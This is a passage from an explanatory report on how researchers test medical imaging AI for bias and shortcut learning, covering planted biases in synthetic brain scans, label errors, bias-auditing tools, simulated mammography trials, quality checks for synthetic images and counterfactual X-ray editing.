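Comparing accuracy between the groups would not have exposed the problem either. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.2% among subjects with the feature and from 84.4% to 87.2% among those without it. Most subjects with the feature were diseased, so the extra cases the network caught outnumbered its extra false alarms. Most subjects without the feature were healthy, so the false alarms it avoided outnumbered the extra cases it missed. The harm shows up only when sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are calculated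 separately for each group.

The rates in the table imply that if the feature were equally common in diseased and healthy people, the near-bias network would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the network trained without the bias. If the split were reversed, with the feature in 30% of diseased and 70% of healthy people, the near-bias network's accuracy would drop to about 79%.

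This experiment tests a way of training a model. Hospitals can't run it on diagnostic software they buy, because they have no access to the training data. The groups are also hypothetical. No real population has this particular change in the putamen, and the 22 points do not estimate how much worse any product serves women, older people or patients of a particular hospital. The researchers used a single type of network, and they say their results probably don't carry over directly to models trained on real data.

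### Three remedies for a known bias

Since the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the data, they could also check whether a remedy fixed it. They tried three.

Reweighing gives some training scans more weight than others, so that the weighted share of subjects with the feature is the same among diseased and healthy subjects. Under the usual formula, a diseased subject without the feature would get a weight of about 1.7, and one with it about 0.7. Reweighing nearly eliminated the gap between the groups. With the near bias, sensitivity was 84.3% in one group and 84.7% in the other. Accuracy fell to 84.3%, about the same as without any bias, which suggests that the extra three points had come from the shortcut. A developer who chose between the two models by accuracy on this test set would have picked the biased one.

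Unlearning trains the network to diagnose the disease while removing whatever would let a second classifier recognise the group. The second classifier then did no better than chance, but the near bias still widened the gap in sensitivity by 12 points. The researchers suggest that the feature and the disease may have looked too similar for the network to separate them fully. When they applied unlearning to the data with no bias, average accuracy dropped to 79.3% and varied much more between runs, so unlearning can make a network worse if a developer wrongly assumes the data are biased.

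For the third remedy, the researchers trained a separate model for each group. With the near bias, the sensitivities were 92.7% and 72.1%, a gap as wide as with no remedy. By the researchers' main measure, this remedy still worked almost as well as reweighing, because the measure compares separate models trained with the bias to separate models trained without it. The models trained without the bias already had a gap of 23 points, and the near bias added nothing to it.

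The remedy had created this gap. One model learned from a group in which 70% of subjects were diseased and the other from a group in which 30% were, and each came to favour the diagnosis more common in its group. The cause was clear because nothing in the scans distinguished the two groups in the no-bias version. With real patients, a developer would have seen only that the gap persisted and might have looked for its cause in the patients' anatomy.

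Debiasing a model on one dataset may not make it fair on another. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models that researchers debiased with data from one hospital and then tested on patients from five other hospital datasets. The models remained accurate overall, but some had large gaps in accuracy between patient groups.

### Later experiments with simulated scans

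Some audits check whether a network has encoded a patient's group. The unlearning result suggests that this is a poor guide to harm, because a gap remained after the group could no longer be read from the network. Conversely, *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models* (2024), which also used synthetic brain scans, found that networks sometimes encoded a bias strongly without using it as a shortcut. When the scans contained several biases, differences in brightness influenced the diagnosis more than differences in shape, so a test that plants only shape changes may miss stronger shortcuts.

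Researchers can use planted effects to check the detection tools themselves. *ShortKit-ML* ran 12 shortcut-detection methods on synthetic data, and three of them reported shortcuts when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but that rule would have missed the smallest planted effect, which only five methods detected.

Other teams have varied the strength of the bias or where it appears in the data. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) used SimBA to make a weak and a strong version of a deformation, each in half of 312 scans. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the deformation matched the disease label 65% of the time in the training, validation and test scans. The validation scans included the bias because developers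 often can't obtain validation data without it. With this design, however, a model can raise its overall accuracy by using the shortcut, as in the work by Stanley's team.

SimBA changes the shape of a brain region without setting its volume, and it has no equations linking a patient's characteristics to the scan. Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added volume control and such equations in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*. A researcher can specify, for example, that a region's volume depends on age plus some random variation, and the program expands or shrinks the region to match. The volumes came within 0.3% to 2.7% of their targets. The team then used data from these scans to test five methods for inferring causes. The methods often reported connections that the researchers had not put there. This error would be hard to prove with real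 scans, where nobody knows all the causes.

### Wrong labels in the training data

In all these experiments the disease labels were correct. Real labels are often wrong, and the errors may fall mainly on one group of patients, for instance because a less experienced radiologist works at the hospital that serves them. Researchers can also plant such errors by changing the labels without changing the images.

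Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, planted label errors in datasets of real skin photographs, eye photographs and chest X-rays. They split the patients into two groups by sex, age, race or skin type, and relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They trained models on these labels and tested them on the original ones.

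They argued that the harm depends on whether the network can tell from the image which group a patient belongs to. What it learns about an image x is an average over the groups a:

P(disease | x) = Σₐ P(disease | x, a) × P(a | x)

Suppose a quarter of the diseased patients in one group are labelled healthy, and a diseased patient from that group has an image that should get a 60% probability of disease. If the network can identify the patient's group from the image, it learns to predict 0.75 × 60% = 45%, which falls below a 50% threshold, and the disease is missed. If it can't tell the groups apart and they are equally common, it learns to predict the average of 45% and 60%, or 52.5%, for such images from either group. This lowers the predicted probability for both groups, but the patient still gets the right diagnosis.

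The experimental results were largely consistent with this. Networks could recognise a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, with an AUC of 0.98 or more, but much less well from a photograph of the retina, with an AUC of 0.64. In the five comparisons where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to recognise, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Jones and colleagues point out that checks for gaps between groups can therefore miss label bias when the groups are hard to tell apart, because any harm is spread evenly across them.

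Wrong labels can do more damage when they are used to set an alarm threshold than when they are used to train the model. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues trained a network to sort mammograms into dense and less dense breast tissue. They grouped the mammograms by which of three companies made the machine, which the network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. They then set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms on a validation set, and tested the network against the original labels.

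One maker, Hologic, accounted for 89% of the images. When Hologic's training images had label errors but the validation labels were correct, sensitivity on Hologic's images was 89.8%, close to the 91.5% of a network trained on correct labels. When the validation set had the same kind of errors, sensitivity fell to 51.8%. Some images that the network correctly called dense were labeled "not dense" and counted as false alarms. To bring the false-alarm rate back to 10%, the threshold had to rise until the network missed nearly half of the dense cases.

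When the label errors affected only Fujifilm's images, 2.7% of the total, sensitivity for that group fell from 92.3% to 75.0%, even though the validation labels were correct. The network had learned to give Fujifilm's images lower scores, but the threshold depended mostly on Hologic's images. Both studies assume that the original labels were correct, which is doubtful for datasets of this size, and neither could measure errors that existed before the researchers added their own.

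### Wrong labels in the test set

Errors in the reference diagnoses distort a system's measured accuracy, even when the system works well. Suppose a system chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 95% of cases, and 5% of the reference diagnoses are wrong at random. The system's answer matches the reference, and so counts as correct, when both are right, in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases. The two also match when both are wrong, in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, because there are only two possible diagnoses. The measured accuracy is therefore 90.5%.

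In general, if the true accuracy is a and a share e of the reference diagnoses is wrong, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A tester who knows the label error rate e can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), which here is 0.855 / 0.9 = 95%. Random errors of this kind shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two systems, here by a tenth, but on average they don't change which one scores higher.

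Label errors can lower measured sensitivity far more than measured accuracy when the disease is uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, random errors in 5% of the labels would mark 5 of them as healthy and 45 healthy patients as diseased. A system with 95% sensitivity and specificity would then flag about 92 of the 140 patients labelled as diseased, so its measured sensitivity would be 66%. Most of the apparent misses would be healthy people whom the system correctly cleared.

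The correction fails when errors are systematic, because it assumes that the system's errors are independent of the labelling errors. A system that learned from the same doctors who labelled the test set may have learned their mistakes. If it and the doctors are wrong about the same 5% of patients, it scores 100%, while a system that got every patient right would score 95% and appear worse. If they are each wrong about a different 5%, the first system scores 90%. A system with a true accuracy of 95% can therefore score anywhere from 90% to 100%, even though the number of wrong labels is the same.

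If the wrong labels are concentrated in one group, they can also create or hide a gap between groups. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the difference in sensitivity between groups as one of the two most common measures of fairness, and it depends on accurate labels in each group. Specialists can recheck a sample of labels, but the sample must include enough from each group to estimate that group's error rate. Rechecking only the cases where the system disagreed with the label would find some wrong labels but miss those where the system had made the same mistake.

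### Choosing which bias to plant

Stanley's team altered one region next to the diseased one and another far from it, and did not intend the changes to imitate any real group of patients. A developer who wants to know whether a particular dataset is safe to train on needs to plant a bias that resembles one the data might contain. Such biases are common. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* found that, across 13 clinical datasets, ordinary testing overestimated accuracy by 20% on average compared with testing on outside data, and attributes the gap to hidden shortcuts.

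Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have built a method called G-AUDIT to look for possible sources of bias. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), a report on the method's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives an example with images from two skin clinics. One clinic treated mainly high-risk patients and the other was a general practice. They used different cameras, and one of them regularly put rulers in its photographs. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer.

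Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the method scores each recorded attribute, such as the camera or the patient's age, on two measures. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the diagnosis Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. On the adjusted scale, 0 means that the attribute gives no information about the diagnosis and 1 means that it completely determines the diagnosis. Detectability is how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image, text or table of values. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a likely shortcut, because a model must be able to detect an attribute to exploit it.

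A network can predict an attribute better than chance without detecting it in the images. In *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues left the skin images unchanged but recorded an imaginary artifact as present, more often in the malignant cases. A network trained to find the artifact did better than chance because it recognised malignancy and guessed from that. The method therefore tests whether a network can detect the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, and by that measure the imaginary artifact was undetectable.

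The same team also planted real artifacts and reversed their link to the diagnosis at test, so that every benign image had the artifact and no malignant one did. When the artifact had been a strong clue in training, the AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops, which supports using the utility and detectability scores to decide what to test.

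In a public collection of 25,331 skin images, the year and the original image's height and width scored highest on utility and detectability combined, with utility of about 0.05 and detectability of 0.86 to 0.89. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or clinic. The original size was still detectable after the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour had a utility of zero in this collection, so an audit limited to patients' personal characteristics would have missed the main risks.

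If a yes-or-no feature and a disease each occur in half the cases, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a split of about 63/37. The 70/30 split in the brain scans has a utility of 0.12. By this measure, Stanley's team planted a stronger bias than the one G-AUDIT found in the skin images, so a realistic test would use a weaker one.

G-AUDIT plants bias by adding an obvious marker, such as a watermark, to the training images and varying how closely it matches the diagnosis. A model is trained at each level and tested on images where the marker follows the same pattern and on images where the pattern is reversed. When the marker matched the diagnosis as closely as the year and image size did, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on the reversed images. This is a rough upper limit, because a watermark is easier to detect than most real attributes and a clinic is unlikely to reverse the pattern completely.

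The scores cannot show whether an attribute is a legitimate clue. In an audit of intensive care records, missing temperature readings and ventilator use were both highly detectable. Ventilator use is evidence of how ill a patient is, while a missing temperature may reflect only how a ward keeps its records. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to clinical experts to judge which attributes are legitimate.

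The method is also limited to attributes that somebody recorded. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a check for unrecorded ones, which is to cut a small patch of blank background from every image and train a network on the patches alone. On endoscopy images with eight equally likely answers, a network trained and tested only on 20-by-20-pixel patches was right 30.75% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The patches showed none of the patient's anatomy, so the network must have used something about how the images were made. The check does not identify that feature, and developers can't plant it until they know what it is.

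## Simulated patients and scanners

SimBA makes a brain scan by deforming an existing one, so it does not simulate the scanner. Scientists at the FDA simulate both the patient and the scanner, mostly for breast imaging. They can enlarge a tumour or lower the radiation dose, then produce the image again with everything else unchanged.

### How M-SYNTH makes a mammogram

Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, describe M-SYNTH, a public collection of simulated mammograms. Their process consists of two functions. A breast model D turns a list of properties x, such as the density of the breast and the size of the mass, into a digital object. A scanner model I turns that object and a list of machine settings y into an image:

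image = I(D(x), y)

In practice, this takes four steps:

1. A program fills a breast-shaped volume with randomly generated fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments.
2. Engineering software computes how the breast flattens when a mammography machine compresses it. The final thickness is 3.5 cm for the densest breasts, which are also the smallest, and 6 cm for the fattiest.
3. In half of the breasts, the program inserts a mass with spiky edges. It picks the position at random from the places where the milk ducts end, a common starting point for cancer.
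4. Another program follows simulated X-ray photons through the breast, using random numbers to decide where each one scatters or stops. The detector imitates that of a commercial Siemens machine. Fewer photons give a grainier image, as a lower dose does in a real machine.

The researchers varied four properties:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Breast density | fatty, scattered, heterogeneously dense, dense |
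| Radius of the mass | 5, 7 or 9 mm |
| Density of the mass, relative to glandular tissue | 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 |
| Radiation dose, relative to the recommended dose | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% |

The 9 mm masses don't fit into the two densest types of breast, which leaves 150 combinations. With 300 digital breasts of each density, or 1,200 in total, that makes about 45,000 images. A cluster of graphics processors produced them in about two weeks.

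In M-SYNTH, two images of one simulated breast at different doses form a counterfactual pair, and the files give the position of the mass. Doctors could not ethically X-ray a real woman five times to compare doses, and researchers cannot enlarge her tumour to see how a system responds. Patients' records also rarely contain the exact outline of a mass.

### Tests on the simulated mammograms

Sizikova's team trained a standard image network to predict whether a mammogram contained a mass. For each combination of properties, they used 200 images for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They compared AUCs between conditions and did not score individual pairs.

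The network detected large or dense masses more easily than small or faint ones. In most comparisons it did best in fatty breasts and worst in dense ones, which matches clinical experience. A network trained on one type of breast did worse on the others. The researchers expected most of these trends, so the results are better evidence that the simulator works properly than they are a source of new knowledge about the network. The effect of dose is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, performance drops as the dose falls, but in the results section dose made very little difference.

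The second experiment would interest a hospital more because its network learned from real patients. The team trained it on 410 mammograms from INbreast, a Portuguese collection, and tested it on the simulated images. Its AUCs were lower, but the trends were similar. The researchers had not matched the doses or machine settings of the two collections, so the lower scores may partly reflect how different the images look.

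Each AUC comes from only 50 test images, about half of them with a mass. If the true AUC were 0.80, a standard approximation puts the measured value between roughly 0.68 and 0.92 95% of the time. The team retrained the network from different random starting points, but that doesn't make the test set any larger. A small difference between two conditions could easily be chance. A trend that recurs across many conditions is more convincing, though less so if the same breasts appear in all of them.

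Sizikova and colleagues propose the method for comparing performance between conditions. They warn that it may not fully indicate absolute performance, or even trends, in the real world. A tester could use M-SYNTH to check whether a product has particular trouble with small masses in dense breasts, but not to estimate how many cancers it would miss.

### A simulated trial beside a human one

In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) had already put the software behind M-SYNTH through a harder test, using it to repeat a clinical trial without patients. The simulated trial, called VICTRE, compared two imaging methods rather than two AI systems: digital mammography, which takes a flat picture, and digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices.

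In the human trial, 31 radiologists read images from 326 women, who each had both examinations and so were exposed to radiation twice. VICTRE used 2,986 digital breasts and 30 computational readers, which were copies of one mathematical detector, each trained on different samples.

| | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
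| Gain from tomosynthesis | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Gain for masses | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Gain for microcalcifications | 0.027 | −0.047 |

The overall gains agree to within the standard error of the human result (0.017), but the AUCs themselves were 0.08 to 0.10 higher in the simulation. The simulation therefore predicted the difference between the two methods much better than it predicted the performance of either. One likely reason for the higher AUCs is that the computational readers had an easier task. As *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains, the researchers specified the shape and location of the target in advance, whereas a radiologist has to search the breast.

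Badano's team had adjusted the lesions until performance on mammograms was close to published figures. But they did not analyse tomosynthesis performance while developing the models, so they could not have tuned the simulation to produce the gain.

The two trials gave opposite results for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. Tomosynthesis was better for these in the simulation and worse in the human trial, so anyone who relied on the simulation alone could have been wrong about which method shows them better. Badano and colleagues call the trials consistent because the gain was larger for masses than for microcalcifications in both. The human result is based on only 29 calcified lesions and is compatible with no difference between the methods. Still, the two results differ by 0.074, or about 2.3 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce only about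 2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the specks may have looked sharper in the simulation because digital patients don't move.

VICTRE took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the human trial, and the team estimated that it needed a third of the resources. The potential savings are larger for bigger studies. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* mentions a clinical trial of the same two technologies with more than 100,000 patients.

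### Tomosynthesis and skin

*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025) extends the M-SYNTH approach to tomosynthesis. It has 9,000 images, half with a lesion, and shows each breast in both mammography and tomosynthesis. It replaces M-SYNTH's ready-made masses with a growth model in which a tumour spreads more easily into soft tissue than stiff tissue. The sizes are again 5, 7 and 9 mm, but the T-SYNTH paper gives these as diameters and the M-SYNTH paper as radii, so a tester should check the files before claiming that a system can detect masses of a certain size.

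T-SYNTH includes cases that are hard to collect from patients. The real images available to the team, from Emory University's EMBED collection, included 732 with findings in heterogeneously dense breasts but only 98 in the densest type, 31 of them in the test set. T-SYNTH has 900 images with lesions in the densest type. A network trained and tested on T-SYNTH found more of the lesions when they were larger or denser and when the breast was less dense.

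Wiedeman's team argue that they can attribute such differences to the property in question because the groups are balanced. This holds for lesion density, but it holds for breast density only if the comparison leaves out the 9 mm lesions, which appear only in the two less dense breast types. The team also acknowledge a visible gap between their images and real ones. Much of it comes from the software that turns raw measurements into a picture, which manufacturers keep secret.

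*S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) is a counterpart for skin. It builds a block of skin from layers of tissue, blood vessels, hair and a lesion, then computes how light travels through it. The tester can darken the skin by increasing the share of pigment particles while keeping the lesion the same. Real image collections are poorly suited to comparing the same lesion across skin tones. Kim's team cite a review of 70 studies of AI for close-up skin images, of which only seven reported skin tones for at least one dataset.

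Networks trained on real photographs did worse on simulated skin that was darker or contained more blood, and on lesions with irregular shapes. Hair had a small effect. As with the mammograms, scores were lower than on real images but varied in a similar way with skin colour and the shape and size of the lesion. However, the networks only had to outline the lesion, and S-SYNTH does not model any particular disease, so it cannot yet show whether a system mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole more often on dark skin.

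*Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) describes similar virtual trials for positron emission tomography (PET), which images a radioactive tracer in the body.

### Generated images with impossible anatomy

A physics simulation can show only the variation that its programmers included. Learned generators take their variation from real images and often run faster. But they cannot recover details of the body that the scanner did not record, and they have no built-in rules of anatomy, such as that a breast has one nipple.

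Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, collected examples of errors in synthetic images, including chest X-rays with pacemakers and tubes in impossible places and mammograms with several nipples. The images still did well on the usual measures of quality. One of these is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers and compares the distributions of those numbers in the real and generated sets. A lower FID means a closer match. Because FID compares whole sets, a few mammograms with extra nipples have little effect on it.

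*Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find individual faulty images. One program traces the outline of the breast and records how sharply it turns at each point. A nipple causes one sharp turn, so several sharp turns are suspicious. A second program, fitted to breast outlines from real patients, then ranks the generated images from most to least unusual.

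The team tried this on two sets of generated mammograms, one from a diffusion model trained on Swedish patients and the other from a generative adversarial network trained on Vietnamese patients. Without seeing the ranking, three imaging scientists compared pairs of images and chose the one with the more abnormal shape. They chose images from the most unusual 1% in 66% of comparisons for the Swedish set and 68% for the Vietnamese set. For images from the least unusual 90%, the figures were 37% and 39%. Random choices would have given 50% for every group.

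A tester choosing between the sets by FID would probably have picked the Swedish one, which had the better score (22 compared with 43) but appeared to contain a larger share of images with malformed breasts. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because each FID compares a set with its own training images.

The method checks only the outline, so it would miss an impossible structure inside the breast. It can also reject images of real patients. When the team ran it on real mammograms, the images it ranked as most unusual included some with missing nipples, skin folds or outlines of the kind that surgical scars can cause. A tester who automatically deleted the most unusual images from a mixed test set would remove some of the outliers that matter most for testing a diagnostic system. Deshpande and colleagues did not study whether the faults affect diagnosis.

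### Seven criteria for synthetic data

Zamzmi's team proposed a broader check, with seven criteria that all begin with C:

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely the synthetic data match the distribution of patient data |
| Coverage | How much of the variety among patients the data include |
| Constraint | Whether the data respect anatomical, biological and other known limits |
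| Completeness | Whether the data contain all the details the task requires |
| Compliance | Whether the data meet privacy rules and format standards |
| Comprehension | How clearly the documentation explains the way the data were made |
| Consistency | Whether quality is stable across patient groups and over time |

Zamzmi and colleagues expect simulations to do better than learned generators on comprehension, because their settings are explicit. The criteria also apply to text. In one of their examples, a language model summarised a patient's record and added a swollen leg that was not in it. Measures based on matching words do not detect this kind of error.

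Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, turned the scheme into software called ScoreCard. It calculates scores for five of the criteria, provides a checklist for comprehension, and leaves compliance to whoever supplies the data. For constraint, it uses the constraint violation rate (CVR), the share of synthetic samples that break at least one rule:

CVR = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

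N is the number of samples, and I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if sample sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum counts a sample once, however many rules it breaks. If four of 100 mammograms have an extra nipple, three have a malformed outline, and two have both faults, the rate is (4 + 3 − 2) / 100 = 5%.

The rate is only as good as the rules. ScoreCard currently checks mostly whether features such as average brightness stay within the range found in real images, so a mammogram with two nipples could easily pass.

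Kahaki's team tried the software on mammograms, head CT scans and pathology images, which show stained tissue under a microscope. The table gives two of the scores, similarity and overlap. Similarity compares the distributions of image features. Overlap is the area that the real and synthetic images share on a two-dimensional map of those features, divided by the total area they cover. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect match.

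| Synthetic images | Method | Similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology, before fine-tuning | Diffusion model | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Pathology, after fine-tuning | Diffusion model | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Mammograms, Vietnamese training data | Adversarial network | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Mammograms, Swedish training data | Diffusion model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Head CT without contrast agent | Physics simulation | near 0 | low |
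| Head CT with contrast agent | Physics simulation | 0.03 | low |

In one report on synthetic pathology images, 1% to 5% of the images fell outside the range of real images on individual features, most notably brightness and colour. The share that failed on at least one feature could be higher, because different images may fail on different features. But the ranges came from only 16 real images, so some images outside them may show normal tissue. The synthetic set was also missing about 44% of its accompanying information, such as patient details, compared with about 12% for the real set. Testers would need those details to compare a system's performance between patient groups.

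The mammograms are the same two collections that Deshpande's team examined, this time compared with those of American patients. The Swedish set again did better on both similarity and overlap, although it seemed to have more faulty shapes. The two sets differ in both generator type and patients, so the comparison can't show which caused the result.

The physics simulations did worst. All 2,000 simulated head scans started from one detailed digital head, in which the researchers varied the arteries at the base of the brain. The 1,800 real scans came from machines made by at least five manufacturers, with X-ray tube voltages from 70 to 150 kilovolts and slices from under 0.5 mm to over 10 mm thick. The simulated scans covered only a small part of the real scans' variation in brightness. Some mismatch was predictable for the simulated scans without a contrast agent, because all the real patients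 had received one, but the simulated scans with the agent scored hardly any better. A diagnostic model could do well on all the simulated scans and still fail on a real scan from an unfamiliar machine.

ScoreCard does not set pass marks, because the meaning of a score depends on the type of image and its intended use. Kahaki and colleagues are still investigating how the scores relate to the performance of AI models. For now, a tester can use a low score to help find out what a collection lacks, but a high score doesn't establish that the collection is suitable for testing a particular diagnostic system.

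## Real images with one feature edited

The simulated head scans that Kahaki's team examined covered only a small part of the variation in real ones. Edited X-rays keep that variation because everything outside the edit comes from a real patient and a real machine. The edit is the weak point, because it has to change only one feature and shouldn't leave marks that the system under test can react to.

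### How a diffusion model edits an X-ray

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's conclusion or a list of findings as its caption. The model learned to estimate the noise in a noisy X-ray. An edit starts from a real X-ray instead of pure noise:

1. A program adds more and more noise to the X-ray and stores each noisy version. It also works out the random terms that would lead the model back from the noisiest version to the original.
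2. The model removes the noise step by step, using the same random terms, which keeps most of the anatomy in place.
3. At each step, a written prompt steers the result. To remove a disease, the researchers used "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common phrase for a normal chest X-ray.

For the steering, the model estimates the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

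noise estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w = 1, the model simply follows the prompt. RadEdit uses w = 15, so that the disease disappears completely.

### Why RadEdit needs two masks

Editing an image with only a prompt can also change other features the model associates with that prompt. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so the two tend to appear together in the training images. When Pérez-García's team removed a pneumothorax with an earlier prompt-only method, the drain disappeared too. In an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, the same method erased the side marker and changed the field of view.

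An edit that removes both the pneumothorax and the chest drain can't show whether a network is detecting the drain instead of the disease. A network that detects only drains would correctly output "no pneumothorax" for the edited image and pass the test.

Restricting the edit to one region, or mask, helps only partly. Another earlier method chooses the mask automatically, and its masks often included the drain. Their overlap with experts' outlines of the pneumothorax was 18.4 on the Dice scale, where 100 is a perfect match. A hand-drawn mask solves that problem but can leave a visible edge, because the edit cannot change anything outside the mask. When the researchers added consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) beside the heart, a dark gap remained between the two.

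RadEdit therefore uses an edit mask for what must change and a keep mask for what must stay. The prompt acts only inside the edit mask. Inside the keep mask, the program puts back the stored version of the original after every step. The model may adjust the rest of the image, without the prompt, so that the edit blends in. To remove a pneumothorax but not the drain, the researchers put the edit mask over the pneumothorax and the keep mask over the drain.

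This works only if the linked features are in different places. Someone also has to suspect the link and outline the features.

### RadEdit's three experiments

Each experiment compared two networks, one that the researchers expected to fail and one trained on more suitable data. The first two rows of the table give accuracy, and the other three give the Dice overlap between the network's outline of the lungs and the correct outline.

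| Edit | First network, real → edited | Comparison network, real → edited |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed, hospital's markers kept | 99.1% → 5.5% | 74.4% → 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | 93.3% → 17.9% | 93.7% → 81.7% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) added | 97.4 → 93.8 | 95.5 → 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 97.4 → 85.0 | 95.5 → 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 97.4 → 85.9 | 95.5 → 88.1 |

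The COVID-19 experiment simulated an acquisition shift, a change in how or where the images are made. The first network was trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, as in the earlier work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. The comparison network was trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same collection. The researchers removed the signs of disease from positive X-rays, which left 2,774 negative images with the positive collection's markers. The first network still classified nearly all of them as positive, while the comparison network did about equally well on real and edited images.

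The fall from 99.1% to 5.5% overstates the change somewhat, because the two test sets differ in more than the edit. The real set contained both positive and negative cases, while every edited image was negative, so a network that always answered "positive" would score zero on the edited set. The real test set also had only 384 positive X-rays, so most of the edited images probably came from X-rays that the networks had seen in training. But the comparison network had trained on the same positive X-rays, so familiarity alone can't explain why the first network did so much worse.

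For pneumothorax, Pérez-García and colleagues simulated a manifestation shift, in which the disease appears with different visible features. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced 629. The comparison network, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax, lost 12 points. The researchers think it still relied on drains to some extent, but traces of pneumothorax left after editing could also have caused the drop.

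The last experiment simulated a population shift, a change in the patients themselves. The first network had learned to outline lungs from 911 X-rays of mostly healthy people, and the comparison network from 169,206 X-rays of people with various conditions. The gap between them was much smaller in this experiment. A pacemaker lowered the first network's score by 12.4 points and the comparison network's by 8.2.

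This test requires the lungs to stay exactly where they were, because the researchers scored the networks against the original lung outlines. To check this, they also added edema with the prompt-only method. The comparison network's overlap fell to about 80, compared with 93.9 when RadEdit made the same edit. Without the masks, the researchers could have mistaken a shift in the lung border for a failure of the network.

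### The same scan for a different patient

Masks are little use for changing a patient's race, sex or age, so Ma and colleagues redrew the whole image. They used their own synthetic benchmarks and two large collections of real chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In the real X-rays, they changed only self-reported race.

The researchers trained 100 classifiers for each of two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to recognise five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Their generator made an Asian, a Black and a White version of each test X-ray. The test for differences between the versions flagged 96.3% of the strongly biased classifiers on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC-CXR. It also flagged 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased classifiers, respectively.

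Nobody knows which of these classifiers were truly biased. Ma's team estimated bias from how often a classifier's average prediction stayed the same when race changed, using the generator's representation of the images. If the generator also changed the heart when it changed the race, both the test and the estimate could wrongly count a fair classifier as biased. The synthetic benchmarks are better evidence of the method's accuracy because the truth was known there.

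A radiologist can see whether a chest drain is still in the image, but people can't recognise race from an X-ray, though networks can. Ma and colleagues therefore used a network to check the edits. The network distinguished real X-rays of White and Black patients with an AUC of 0.98, which fell to 0.56 when generated images replaced the real ones for one of the groups.

A tester who edits age or sex also has to decide which of its effects on the body to include. If an editor makes a brain scan look older and lets the brain shrink as it usually does with age, a higher predicted risk of dementia may be correct.

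A team at Emory University generated entirely new X-rays for a chosen age, sex, race and disease, according to *Addressing Bias in Imaging AI to Improve Patient Equity*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. Researchers can use such X-rays to compare groups, but not two versions of one patient.

### Edits that doctors interpret

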